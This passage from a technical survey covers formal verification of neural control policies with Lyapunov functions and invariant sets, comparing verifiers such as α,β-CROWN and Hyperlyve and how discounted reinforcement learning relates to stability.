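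When a candidate V fails, Hyperlyve returns a counterexample for every failing piece, and the training program uses them to improve V. On one early candidate for the three-variable Lorenz system, it found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds. Yang and colleagues use less computation by following gradients to find counterexamples during training and running the verifier only after training has finished.

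Hyperlyve accepts any closed loop with continuously differentiable dynamics, which allows policies with tanh units but generally excludes ReLU policies. It slows down when the Lyapunov function V has many pieces or when the dynamics f are hard to bound on each piece.

Hyperlyve checks that V is positive and falls throughout a chosen domain, but not the edge condition of Lyapunov's theorem. For example, its check succeeds for the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y on the square where both variables lie between −10 and 10. As the previous section showed, the trajectory from (5, 10) leaves this square and passes through about (2981, 2) before it comes back. The check alone guarantees convergence only from sublevel sets of V that fit inside the square, not from the whole square.

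### Checking only the region that the certificate covers

α,β-CROWN and similar verifiers accept a box as their domain, whereas the region to certify is usually a sublevel set of V. Earlier work handled this in two steps. It proved that V falls everywhere in the box and then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside. But this requires V to fall at states the certificate will not cover, including some from which the policy may be unable to recover. When Yang and colleagues tried to train a policy for a six-variable quadrotor in this way, they could always find counterexamples.

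Their own condition puts the restriction into the formula. Let B be the box, x⁺ the next state after x, ρ a threshold and κ a small positive number. Then at every state x in B,

- either V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B,
- or V(x) ≥ ρ.

The certified region S consists of the states in B where V is below ρ. A state in S does not satisfy the second option, so it must satisfy the first. The next state x⁺ is therefore in B and has a lower V, so it is also in S. V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step, so the state converges to the target. Requiring x⁺ to stay in B serves the same purpose as the edge condition.

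S can reach the sides of the box. For example, for the two-dimensional system x⁺ = 0.9x, with V the squared distance from the origin and B the square [−1, 1]², the older method certifies only the disc that touches the sides, although the whole square is invariant and every state in it converges to the origin.

The verifier computes bounds for both options on each smaller box, and the box passes if either option holds throughout it. V needs no separate positivity check, because Yang and colleagues build it from terms that are positive everywhere except at the target. They find the largest ρ that works by repeating the whole verification, raising ρ after a success and lowering it after a failure.

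Li and colleagues (2025) work in continuous time, where the Lyapunov condition contains the product ∇V · f. If V is a neural network, its gradient is a product of weights and slopes from every layer, so there are many multiplications to bound. Li and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN tighter linear bounds for the slopes of tanh and sigmoid units, but the multiplications still make the method slow for systems with more than two variables.

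They also avoid the repeated runs. Their condition uses two thresholds, c₁ and c₂. V must decrease wherever its value lies between them, and wherever the region V ≤ c₂ touches the edge of the box, the state must move inward. Every trajectory that starts in the region V ≤ c₂ then reaches the smaller region V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. If the program finds a counterexample, it moves the nearer threshold just past the value of V at that point and continues. This only narrows the band between the thresholds, so boxes that have passed don't need to be checked again.

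Checking a very thin band of V values is enough to prove invariance. If V falls wherever it is between 0.2 and 0.20001, no trajectory can leave the region V ≤ 0.2. This check doesn't cover how trajectories behave inside the region, so they may not converge.

### Policies that receive only sensor readings

Many policies receive only sensor readings, not the full state. A pendulum's policy, for example, might get the angle but not the speed. Engineers then add an *observer*, a program that keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state. In Yang and colleagues' work, the observer predicts the next state from the current estimate and the action, and a neural network corrects the prediction if the sensor reading differs from the expected one.

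Each new estimate depends on the previous one, so the plant's state x alone no longer determines what happens next. Yang and colleagues therefore add the estimation error, e = x̂ − x, to the state. Together, x and e determine the estimate, the reading, the action, and the next values of x and e. The target is now the desired state with zero error, and the same verification condition applies to the pair (x, e).

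This doubles the number of variables, from two to four for the pendulum and from four to eight for the lidar example, in which a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane has to hold a constant height using six distance readings, each cut off at 5 metres. The proof covers a small error in the starting estimate but not noise in later readings. In the lidar example, the box allows a starting error of at most 0.05 metres in height.

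### Dimension and run time

If a uniform grid covers a box with sides of length 2 using cells with sides of length 0.1, each extra variable multiplies the number of cells by 20. The grid has 400 cells in two dimensions, 64 million in six and about 4 × 10¹⁵ in twelve. At a million cells per second, checking them all would take about a minute in six dimensions and about 130 years in twelve. Branch and bound needs fewer cells because it divides only those where the check fails, but it usually still needs many small cells near the target and near the edge of the region of attraction.

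The table lists measured times. Numbers joined by hyphens are the units in each hidden layer.

| Work | System | Variables | Networks | Result proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Pendulum | 2 | policy 8-8-8-8, V 16-16-8 | convergence from a region, discrete time | 33 s |
| | Pendulum, angle reading only | 4 | policy 8-8-8, observer 8-8, quadratic V | same | 94 s |
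| | Planar quadrotor | 6 | policy 8-8, quadratic V | same | 1.1 h |
| | Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | policy 8-8, observer 8-8, quadratic V | same | 8.9 h |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Six test cases | 2 | neural policy and V | convergence to a small set around the target, continuous time | 3–4 s each |
| | Cart-pole | 4 | neural policy and V | same | 76,443 s (21 h) |
| | Planar quadrotor | 6 | neural policy and V | invariance only | 209,504 s (58 h) |
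| Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026 | Pendulum | 2 | policy 6-6, V 8-8 | V falls throughout a domain, continuous time | 11 s |
| | Lorenz system | 3 | no policy, V 24-24 | same | 43 s |
| | Two-joint robot arm | 4 | policy 64-64-64-64, V 14-14-14 | same | 3,194 s |
| | Epidemic on a network | 10 | no policy, V 8-8-8 | same | 77 s |

The times are only roughly comparable. Yang et al. and Li et al. ran α,β-CROWN on networks they had already trained, whereas Hyperlyve's times include learning V. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor without a graphics card. Checking a finished V took 143 seconds for the robot arm and about 3 seconds for the epidemic.

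The lidar example, with eight variables, was an advance in 2024, when solver-based methods had only managed state feedback for systems with two to four. Hyperlyve has since handled a system with ten variables, but one without a policy. Its robot arm system has fewer variables than the lidar example but a much larger policy, with 256 hidden units instead of 16. Li and colleagues also trained a policy for a twelve-variable quadrotor in three dimensions, but they could not formally verify it.

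### What else makes a system hard to verify

The epidemic model has the most variables in the table and one of the shortest times, so the number of variables cannot be the whole story. Its equations explain much of this. If xᵢ is the infection level at node i, then

xᵢ′ = −dᵢxᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)bᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

where dᵢ is the recovery rate, bᵢ the infection rate, and aᵢⱼ records which nodes are connected. Infection levels lie between 0 and 1, and the equations keep them there. The factor 1 − xᵢ can only slow the spread, so leaving it out gives a linear system that spreads the disease at least as fast. If infections in that linear system die out exponentially, a standard theorem supplies positive weights cᵢ for which V = Σ cᵢxᵢ always falls. The same V works for the original model because infections there spread no faster. A single weighted sum is then enough, whether there are ten nodes or a thousand.

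Hyperlyve's V for this model has only 107 affine pieces. Its V for the Lorenz system has 10,868, although that system has just three variables. The robot arm's V has 3,010 pieces, and on each one the program must bound the arm's trigonometric dynamics together with a 256-unit policy.

The form of the condition also affects how long a proof takes. The pendulum with an observer and the cart-pole both have four variables, but the pendulum proof took 94 seconds and the cart-pole proof took 21 hours. The pendulum proof used discrete time and a quadratic V, so there were no neural gradients to multiply. Part of the difference may also come from the size of the regions, since Li and colleagues aimed for much larger ones.

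A condition that only just holds, or only just fails, is harder to check than one with a wide margin. Yarbrough and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN two invalid candidate functions for the robot arm, one from early in training and one from late. It found a counterexample to the early candidate in 2.6 seconds and to the late one in 3,160 seconds. The late candidate failed on only one of its pieces, compared with 545 for the early one.

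Even for the same model, verification time does not always increase with the number of variables. When α,β-CROWN checked V for the epidemic model without the list of pieces, it took 140 seconds with five nodes and 22 seconds with six, but did not finish within an hour with seven or more.

### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest in which the organisers run all the programs on cloud machines of equal cost. Programs earn 10 points for each correct answer and lose 150 for each wrong one. α,β-CROWN won overall, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT.

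One of the benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU, contains a neural policy and a Lyapunov function V for the planar quadrotor. Each problem is to determine whether the Lyapunov stability condition holds in a randomly chosen ring, where V lies between two values. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, which removes the sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies to the imitation rather than to the original equations. Certifying the whole region would also require proofs for rings that cover it without gaps. The time limit for all the problems in a benchmark is six hours in total, less than the lidar proof took on its own.

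Another benchmark, cersyve, tests safety certificates, which must show that the system obeys its constraints and stays in a safe set. It has nine control tasks with two to six variables, and the properties must hold over the entire bounded state space. Most of the other benchmarks cover only a small neighbourhood of a data point, which allows much larger networks. One tests whether small changes to the pixels can change the output of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. That classifier is far larger than any policy in the table, but a proof about one image and its close variants covers very little of the space of possible images.

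The overall ranking sums scores across all benchmarks, so it is a poor guide to performance on Lyapunov problems. In Yarbrough and colleagues' tests, neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck could check the robot arm's V within an hour. On the Lorenz system, however, Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds and Hyperlyve took 11.7.

### Invariant sets for a finished policy

Yang and colleagues train the policy together with V, so they can change the policy until a proof succeeds. A regulator who receives a finished policy from a manufacturer cannot change it. Song, Wang and Yang (October 2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, address this case by looking for an invariant set instead of a Lyapunov function.

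In discrete time, a box is invariant if the closed loop maps every state in it back into the box, and α,β-CROWN can check this directly. But even a simple stable system can fail the test. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin and moves it 10% closer. Every state converges to the origin, yet the corner (1, 1) of the square [−1, 1]² moves to about (0, 1.27), which is outside the square. A disc around the origin would be invariant, but the verifier requires a box.

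Song and colleagues therefore change the coordinates. They train an invertible neural network T that maps the state space to a new space of the same dimension, where they fix a cube C in advance. If F is the closed-loop map, the same step in the new coordinates is

z → T(F(T⁻¹(z)))

Training adjusts T until sampled trajectories that start in C stay there for a few steps. α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the new map sends every point of C back into C. If the proof succeeds, F sends every state of T⁻¹(C) back into that set, so it is invariant in the original coordinates, however curved it is. In the example above, T could map the disc to the cube.

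The method found an invariant set for all 45 systems Song and colleagues tried. A baseline they adapted from a method for a related problem found none and took longer on 40 of the systems. An invariant set is a weaker guarantee than a region of attraction, because the state need not approach the target. The guarantee also holds only at the moments when the controller updates its action. If the plant moves continuously, the state can leave the set briefly between updates, so Song and colleagues require that a margin around the set also avoid the unsafe states.

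## How much of the true region of attraction the proofs recover

A sound certificate covers only states from which the modelled system converges, so the certified region always lies within the true region of attraction. Control theorists call the gap between the two regions *conservatism*. It is zero for the closed loop x′ = −x + x³, where V = x² certifies the entire true region, (−1, 1), but it can be very large for neural policies.

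The size of a published certified region is an imperfect guide to how much of the true region of attraction the proof recovers. Most papers train a new policy along with each new proof method, so a larger certified region may mean that the proof covers more of the true region, or just that the new policy has a larger true region. Only comparisons of proof methods on the same policy can distinguish these explanations, and such comparisons are rare.

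### A region cut down to fit a box

In the earlier example x⁺ = 0.9x, from Yang and colleagues, the method of proof is the only reason the proven region is smaller than the true region of attraction. The domain is the square from −1 to 1 in both variables, and V = x₁² + x₂².

Each step multiplies V by 0.81, so V falls everywhere in the square except at the origin. The older method certifies the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the square. The lowest value of V on the edge is 1, at the middle of each side, so this set is the unit disc, which has area π and covers 79% of the square's area of 4. The corner (1, 1), where V is 2, moves to (0.9, 0.9) and then on towards the origin, but it lies outside the disc.

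Yang and colleagues' own condition holds at every state in the square, so the threshold ρ can exceed 2 and the certified region is the whole square.

The loss grows with the number of variables, because a ball fills a smaller share of the cube around it. For the same system, the older method would certify 31% of the cube with four variables, 8% with six and 1.6% with eight.

Yang and colleagues also applied their condition to models for a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, which another group had already trained and certified by the older method. The certified region grew in both cases, and since neither the policy nor V had changed, the whole gain came from the proof.

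### A function of the wrong shape

The sublevel sets of a quadratic V are ellipses, and the true region of attraction usually isn't one. Two independent copies of the one-variable example show what this costs:

x′ = −x + x³,  y′ = −y + y³

The true region is the open square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. This time the square is a real boundary, since a state outside it never returns. An ellipse inside a square covers at most 79% of it, so no quadratic V can certify more than that, however good the verifier. V = x⁴ + y⁴ also falls throughout the square, and its sublevel set V < 1 covers 93% of it. Using V = x¹⁰ + y¹⁰ instead raises the coverage to 99%.

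Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, trained a neural Lyapunov function V to match the shape of the true region of attraction. The policy was a fixed linear controller for a simulated pendulum with limited torque. Their program simulates trajectories from states just outside the current certified set and labels a state safe if its trajectory enters the set. It then trains V so that a sublevel set includes the safe states, checks the decrease condition again, and repeats. The certified set grew to cover most of the true region, more than either a quadratic or a sum-of-squares Lyapunov function covered. This growth isn't guaranteed in general, because training can get stuck.

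Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, found something similar for the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, a standard two-variable system with no policy. The region they obtained with a neural V came close to the true region, while optimising a quadratic V gained little over using the textbook one.

### Loose bounds, and the hole around the target

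Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic to prove that x′ = −x + x³, evaluated as x + x³ − 2x, is negative between 0 and 1. On a piece from a to b, its upper bound on x′ is b + b³ − 2a. With pieces of width 0.1, this bound is negative only for pieces between about 0.11 and 0.88, although x′ is negative on the whole interval. Pieces of width 0.01 extend the proof to roughly 0.01 and 0.99.

The bounds fail at both ends because x′ is close to zero there. This shrinks the certified region at the outer end and leaves a hole around the target at the inner end.

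The hole is usually tiny. Li and colleagues had full proofs for seven systems in their 2025 work on Zubov's equation, and in those systems the hole took up between 0.003% and 0.08% of the region.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use calculus to handle the states near the target, so their proof covers convergence to the target itself. They choose the quadratic part of V so that, near the target, V′ equals −α‖x‖² plus a remainder that shrinks faster than ‖x‖². They then compute a radius within which the negative term must dominate, so the solver only has to check the states outside it. In the one-variable example, V′ = −2x² + 2x⁴, and the negative term dominates whenever |x| is below 1. The argument requires the linear approximation at the target to be stable and the dynamics to be twice continuously differentiable, which generally rules out ReLU policies.

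### A training domain fixed too early

The closed loop x⁺ = 0.9x converges from every state in the plane. A proof confined to a box cannot certify any state outside it, so even a proof that covers the full square recovers a negligible part of this system's region of attraction.

For some benchmarks, the size of the box had become the main limit on the certified area. The usual box for the pendulum runs from −12 to 12 in both angle and angular velocity, an area of 576. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) certified 505 of it with a generous torque limit, so a perfect proof in the same box could have added only 71. Li and colleagues let the box grow and certified an average area of 2,947.

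Starting with a huge box doesn't solve the problem, because as the number of state variables grows, the region of attraction fills so little of a large box that randomly drawn training states almost always miss it. For the cart-pole, Li and colleagues' final region filled less than 1% of their final box.

### Training a policy together with its Lyapunov function

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, introduced the training loop that most later work adapts. It has two parts. A *learner* adjusts the policy and V on a finite set of states, and a *falsifier* searches the whole domain for a state at which they break one of Lyapunov's conditions. The learner minimises

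average of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V′(x))] + V(0)²

where the average runs over the training states. The terms penalise a negative V, a V that rises, and a V that isn't zero at the target. The falsifier is the solver dReal. Any counterexample it returns joins the training set, and the loop continues until dReal proves that none exists outside a small ball around the target. False alarms from the solver's numerical tolerance do no harm, because they only add training states.

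Chang and colleagues found it hard to learn a good policy from random parameters, so they started the policy from a *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), the best linear policy for a linear approximation of the plant near the target. V could still start from random parameters. They reported regions 300% to 600% larger than LQR's.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), Wu, Kantaros and colleagues extended the approach to a broad class of discrete-time systems, using mixed-integer programming as the verifier. On path tracking, they reported a region of attraction ten times as large as recent neural methods had reached. They also reported the first automatically trained policies with stability proofs for the cart-pole and for PVTOL, a model of an aircraft taking off vertically. Yang and colleagues later found that the PVTOL check had skipped part of the domain, and the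 corrected program could not finish training.

Yang and colleagues find counterexamples by following gradients instead of calling a solver. To enlarge the region during training, they also pick states they want it to include and penalise each one where V is still above the threshold ρ. As the region grows, they pick new states slightly outside it.

A model with no remaining counterexamples can still be hard to verify. V may decrease at every state, but by so little that the verifier's bounds can't confirm it without dividing the domain into a vast number of boxes. Shi and colleagues therefore train on the bounds. Their program divides the domain into boxes, computes an upper bound on the violation in each, and adjusts the policy and V to push these bounds below zero. It splits each box that still fails into two. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million.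 At the end of training, 95.6% of them passed, and α,β-CROWN verified the rest by splitting them further.

The training objective also needs a term for the size of the region. Otherwise the program could satisfy the condition trivially by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, leaving almost no region to certify.

The table gives the certified volumes that Shi and colleagues list. The units differ between systems, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

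| System | Variables | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 53.3 | 239.0 | 505.4 |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.037 | – | 1.35 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | – | 3.29 | 54.4 |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | – | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The same increase in width produces a larger volume ratio when there are more variables. The lidar region's volume grew 164-fold, which in eight dimensions is equivalent to becoming about 1.9 times as wide in every direction. The larger region still fills only about 0.1% of its box.

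### Sampling guided by Zubov's equation

Li and colleagues wanted to remove both the fixed box and the dependence on a good starting policy. They train V, which always lies between 0 and 1, to approximate a solution of Zubov's equation. That solution approaches 1 at the boundary of the true region, so V also provides an estimate of the boundary during training, which they use to choose the states to train on.

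Half of each batch comes from inside the estimated region, where V is below a level c just under 1. The other half comes from states where V is as close to 1 as possible. The program finds both kinds by moving random states along the gradient of V. The mix matters because training only on outside states tends to shrink the region towards the target, while training only on inside states gives no signal to enlarge it.

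Every so often the program simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and keeps those that converge. The new training box is the smallest box containing these trajectories, enlarged by a fixed factor. In one cart-pole run, the box started with limits of 0.4 in every dimension and ended with limits of 4.8, 3.6, 13.2 and 13.2.

V also needs target values to learn from. In Zubov's theory, the right value at x depends on the total cost of the whole trajectory from x, which takes a long simulation to compute. Li and colleagues simulate only a short time T, often about 50 steps of a millisecond, and let the network supply the rest:

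V(x) ≈ tanh( a·(cost from 0 to T) + tanh⁻¹ V(x(T)) )

where a is a positive constant. After this stage, nearly all trajectories from the estimated region converge, but V still has small violations. A second stage removes them with the usual counterexample loop, while a penalty keeps the sublevel sets from moving much.

Li and colleagues trained each system from five random seeds and reran three earlier methods for comparison. The table shows average volumes and includes only the earlier method with the largest average. Their own method succeeded with every seed.

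| System | Variables | Best earlier method (success rate) | Li and colleagues | Ratio | Evidence for the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 20.2 (80%) | 57.6 | 2.9 | formal proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130.3 (60%) | 302.5 | 2.3 | formal proof |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 487.5 (80%) | 2,946.5 | 6.0 | formal proof |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 306.3 (40%) | 1,169.2 | 3.8 | formal proof |
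| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 24.1 (100%) | 122.0 | 5.1 | formal proof |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 2 | 14.9 (100%) | 73.8 | 5.0 | formal proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 (20%) | 306.1 | 330 | formal proof |
| PVTOL | 6 | 49.9 (80%) | 1.91 × 10⁴ | 383 | attack search only |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 (80%) | 6.64 × 10⁶ | 149,000 | attack search only |
| Ducted fan | 6 | – | 4.31 × 10⁴ | – | attack search only |

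According to the paper's summary, the regions are 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The lower figure is too high, since the regions for three of the two-variable systems grew less than fourfold.

The upper figure needs more care. It comes from the quadrotor, where a gradient-based search found no violation but nobody proved that none exists. Shi and colleagues had formally proved their region of 54.4 for a quadrotor of the same kind, so the ratio compares a tested region with regions of a size that others have proved. Li and colleagues' only formal result for the quadrotor is that trajectories cannot leave the region V ≤ 0.2, whereas the tested region extends to V of about 0.89. The earlier methods also worked in a fixed box. The one that Shi and colleagues used has a volume of about 5,400, so no method confined to it could have come near 6.64 million. In linear terms,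 the new region is about seven times as wide in each direction. (For their twelve-variable quadrotor, only simulated trajectories support the region.)

The largest formally proved gain is therefore for the cart-pole, a factor of 330, or about 4.3 in each direction. The earlier method in that comparison succeeded with only one seed in five.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of their method, one at a time, on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. When they replaced Zubov-guided sampling with random sampling, no run passed any check, not even the test on simulated trajectories. Runs with only the second stage, the counterexample loop, also passed none. With only the first stage, every run passed the trajectory test, but none survived the attack search. So the first stage produces a working policy, and the second changes V so that a verifier can accept it.

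### Enlarging a region without retraining

Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarge the box after training instead of keeping it fixed. They train the policy and V on the usual domain and prove the decrease condition there. Then, without changing either network, they try to prove the same condition on a square ring just outside the domain. They continue outward ring by ring until a proof fails. The certified region is the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the enlarged square.

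They compared several forms of V, most of which are positive away from the target by construction, so that only the decrease condition needs a proof. The most successful neural one, PLNet, is half the squared length of G(x) − G(0), where G is a network that changes the distance between any two states by a factor between μ and ν. This keeps V between two quadratics:

½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖²

These bounds also set a minimum size for the largest sublevel set that fits in a square. Outside a square that extends a distance d from the origin in each direction, V is at least ½μ²d². Every state closer to the origin than dμ/ν has a lower V, so the certified region contains a disc of radius dμ/ν. A smaller ratio of ν to μ guarantees a larger disc but limits how much V can adapt to the dynamics.

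Averages over five runs were as follows.

| System | Form of V | Region before enlargement | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PLNet | 132 | 821 |
| Pendulum | quadratic | 60 | 324 |
| Path tracking | PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Path tracking | quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 |

On path tracking, the plain quadratic V's region was at first slightly smaller than the more flexible V's but ended up more than twice as large, because the quadratic's decrease condition continued to hold much further outside the training domain. A more flexible V can fit the training domain better and still extrapolate worse.

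For the pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli also varied ν with μ fixed at 0.5, using one seed. The enlarged region had an area of 1,511 with ν = 1 and 232 with ν = 16. Rounder sublevel sets fit the square better, as expected from the disc argument.

Their method still requires the sublevel set to fit inside the square, a restriction that Yang and colleagues removed. Before enlargement, PLNet certified 23% of the pendulum's square on average. Shi and colleagues certified 88% of a square of the same size with a region that can reach its sides, but they also used a different policy. Nothing seems to prevent a method from checking further rings and also letting the region touch the edge.

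### What a failed proof means

A proof attempt can fail even when the policy is safe. The clearest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues' quadrotor with lidar, where they ran α,β-CROWN twice on the same policy, V and claimed region. It had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the whole domain, but it completed the proof in 0.8 hours when it started from the boxes from training.

Even a genuine counterexample may count only against V. Take the system

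x′ = −x + 4y,  y′ = −y

which converges to the origin from every state. With V = x² + y², the state (1, 1) is a counterexample, because V rises there at a rate of 4. The trajectory does move away from the origin at first, and then it comes back. With V = x² + 5y² the rate of change is −2(x − 2y)² − 2y², which is negative everywhere except at the origin, so this function certifies the same system without any change to it.

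To refute the claim that a policy reaches its target from everywhere in a region, one must find a trajectory that starts in the region and either diverges or settles somewhere else. Finding a state where a particular candidate Lyapunov function V increases is not enough.

States outside a certified region may still be safe. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, a pendulum policy that read only the angle and a quadrotor policy that used lidar both brought the system to its target from many such states. Ranking two policies by the size of their certified regions can therefore be misleading, because the policy with the smaller certified region may have the larger true region of attraction but a less suitable V.

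## Policies trained by reward, and when good performance implies stability

Most neural policies come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the policy to increase a score called the reward. Control theorists usually work with a cost, which is the negative of the reward. Many reinforcement learning programs also train a second network, the *value function*, to predict the total future cost from each state under the policy. If this network were a valid Lyapunov function, ordinary training would also produce a certificate.

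### Future cost as a Lyapunov function

Let ℓ(x) be the cost of one step from state x under the policy, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and let J(x) be the total cost from x onwards. If x⁺ is the next state, then

J(x) = ℓ(x) + J(x⁺)

so J falls by exactly ℓ(x) at every step. J is the discrete-time version of the total cost U that appeared with the converse theorems. The policy need not be optimal. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the cost, the value function of any deterministic policy is a Lyapunov function. The main catch is that J has to be finite, which rules out policies that keep paying a substantial cost forever.

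Reinforcement learning programs usually *discount* the future, multiplying the cost k steps ahead by gᵏ, where g is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting has practical advantages. According to *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026), it shrinks errors and makes the value function smoother. But the equation becomes J(x) = ℓ(x) + gJ(x⁺), which rearranges to

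J(x⁺) − J(x) = [(1 − g)J(x) − ℓ(x)] / g

J now falls only where the cost of the current step exceeds (1 − g)J(x). *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) uses this condition to determine when the value function is still a Lyapunov function.

### A perfect optimiser that diverges

An example from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, has one state variable and a cost of x² + u² per step:

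x⁺ = 2x + u

Without control, the state doubles at every step. The lowest achievable cost has the form J(x) = Px². To find the best action, minimise x² + u² + gP(2x + u)² over u, which gives u = −2gPx/(1 + gP). Substituting this back gives

x⁺ = 2x/(1 + gP),  P = 1 + 4gP/(1 + gP)

The state converges if the factor 2/(1 + gP) is below 1. The factor equals 1 when gP = 1, which makes P = 3 and g = 1/3.

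| g | P | State multiplied each step by | ℓ(x)/x² | (1 − g)P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.16 | 0.42 | 3.49 | 0.42 | converges |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 0.72 | 2.64 | 1.78 | converges |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | stays where it is |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.79 | diverges |

At g = 0.2, the policy exactly minimises the stated cost, yet a state that starts at 1 exceeds 25 after ten steps and eventually leaves every bounded region. Each step costs 1.91 times as much as the one before but has one fifth the weight, so the sum stays finite at 2.24x². Any linear policy that makes the state shrink costs more than 2.5x², so the best score differs from one compatible with stability by only about 12%.

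Gaitsgory and colleagues explain that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, discounting is equivalent to multiplying the plant's dynamics by √g. Here, minimising the discounted cost gives the same policy as minimising the undiscounted cost for the plant x⁺ = √g(2x + u). At g = 0.2 this is roughly x⁺ = 0.89x + 0.45u, which returns to zero without any control. The optimal policy stabilises this scaled plant, and J is a valid Lyapunov function for it, but the real plant is harder to control.

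The threshold also depends on the cost function. If the action penalty is ru² instead of u², the threshold becomes r/(1 + 2r), which approaches 1/2 as r increases.

### When the discount is safe

With one variable and a quadratic value function J, J falls exactly when the state converges. This is no longer true with two variables. In an example by Gaitsgory and colleagues, the optimal policy stabilises the system for g above about 0.311, but J is a Lyapunov function only for g above about 0.334. At g = 0.334, the state still converges, although J rises slightly from some states.

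A larger g is not always safer either. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-variable system that is stable without control. At g = 0 the optimal policy does nothing, so the system stays stable. Between 0.02 and 0.12 the optimal policy destabilises it, and above 0.12 the system is stable again. An existing test based on the value function detects stability only from 0.97 upwards, while the paper's improved test detects it from 0.30. The paper also proves that if the loop is stable, adding a suitable quadratic term to J gives a Lyapunov function, where the added term may be negative in some directions.

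For linear systems with quadratic costs, a discount factor g close enough to 1 guarantees stability under standard assumptions. Postoyan and colleagues prove a weaker result for general nonlinear systems: for any bounded set of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the target, the state moves from the set into the neighbourhood if g is close enough to 1. How close g must be to 1 depends on the system.

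Trained policies are never exactly optimal, but the state can still converge if the error is small enough. Gaitsgory and colleagues measure the error at x as the extra cost of taking the policy's action once and then acting optimally. Suppose J(x) is at most C times the lowest possible one-step cost at x, with C below 1/(1 − g). The state then converges if the error is at most δJ(x) at every x, for some δ below 1/C − (1 − g). In the one-variable example at g = 0.9, this allows an error of up to 14% of J, which covers linear policies that multiply the state by a factor between about 0.07 and 0.77. If the error can exceed this bound by a small constant, the state gets near the target but may not converge to it. These bounds must hold at every state, and a high average reward is little evidence that they hold at rarely visited ones.

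Designers can also choose the cost so that the decrease condition holds. In continuous time, J changes at the rate γJ − ℓ, where γ is the discount rate. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the cost on a known control Lyapunov function and gives conditions under which ℓ exceeds γJ by a margin, so that J decays exponentially. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) proves a related result for stochastic systems and more complex specifications. With a suitable reward, the value function of a policy that meets its specification with probability one encodes a valid certificate. The proof assumes the exact value function, and it is still unknown how errors in a learned one affect the certificate.

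### Letting V rise for a few steps

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, take the value function of a trained policy and add a learned correction φ:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖²

The small positive constant β ensures that V is positive everywhere except at the target. They also relax the decrease condition. If x₁, …, x_M are the next M states after x, they require only that

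(1/M)[σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x)

where the weights σ are non-negative and average at least 1. At least one of the M states must then have a lower V than x, or the weighted average could not be lower. Repeating the argument from that state gives a sequence of ever lower values, never more than M steps apart. Continuity limits how far the state can stray in between.

The system x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.9y, y⁺ = 0.5y is stable, but V = x² + y² fails the ordinary condition because, starting from (0, 1), it rises from 1 to 1.06 before falling to 0.87. With M = 2 and weights 0.2 and 1.8, V satisfies the relaxed condition at every state except the target.

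For linear systems, Long and colleagues turn this into a matrix problem that a computer can solve. In the one-variable example, the one-step test proves stability only for g above 0.809. The two-step test lowers that bound to 0.623, and with longer horizons it approaches the true threshold of 1/3. J itself falls at every g above 1/3, so the gap comes from the test, which bounds J by the undiscounted value function and requires its inequalities to hold for every action, including those the policy never takes.

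### What Long and colleagues proved and what they sampled

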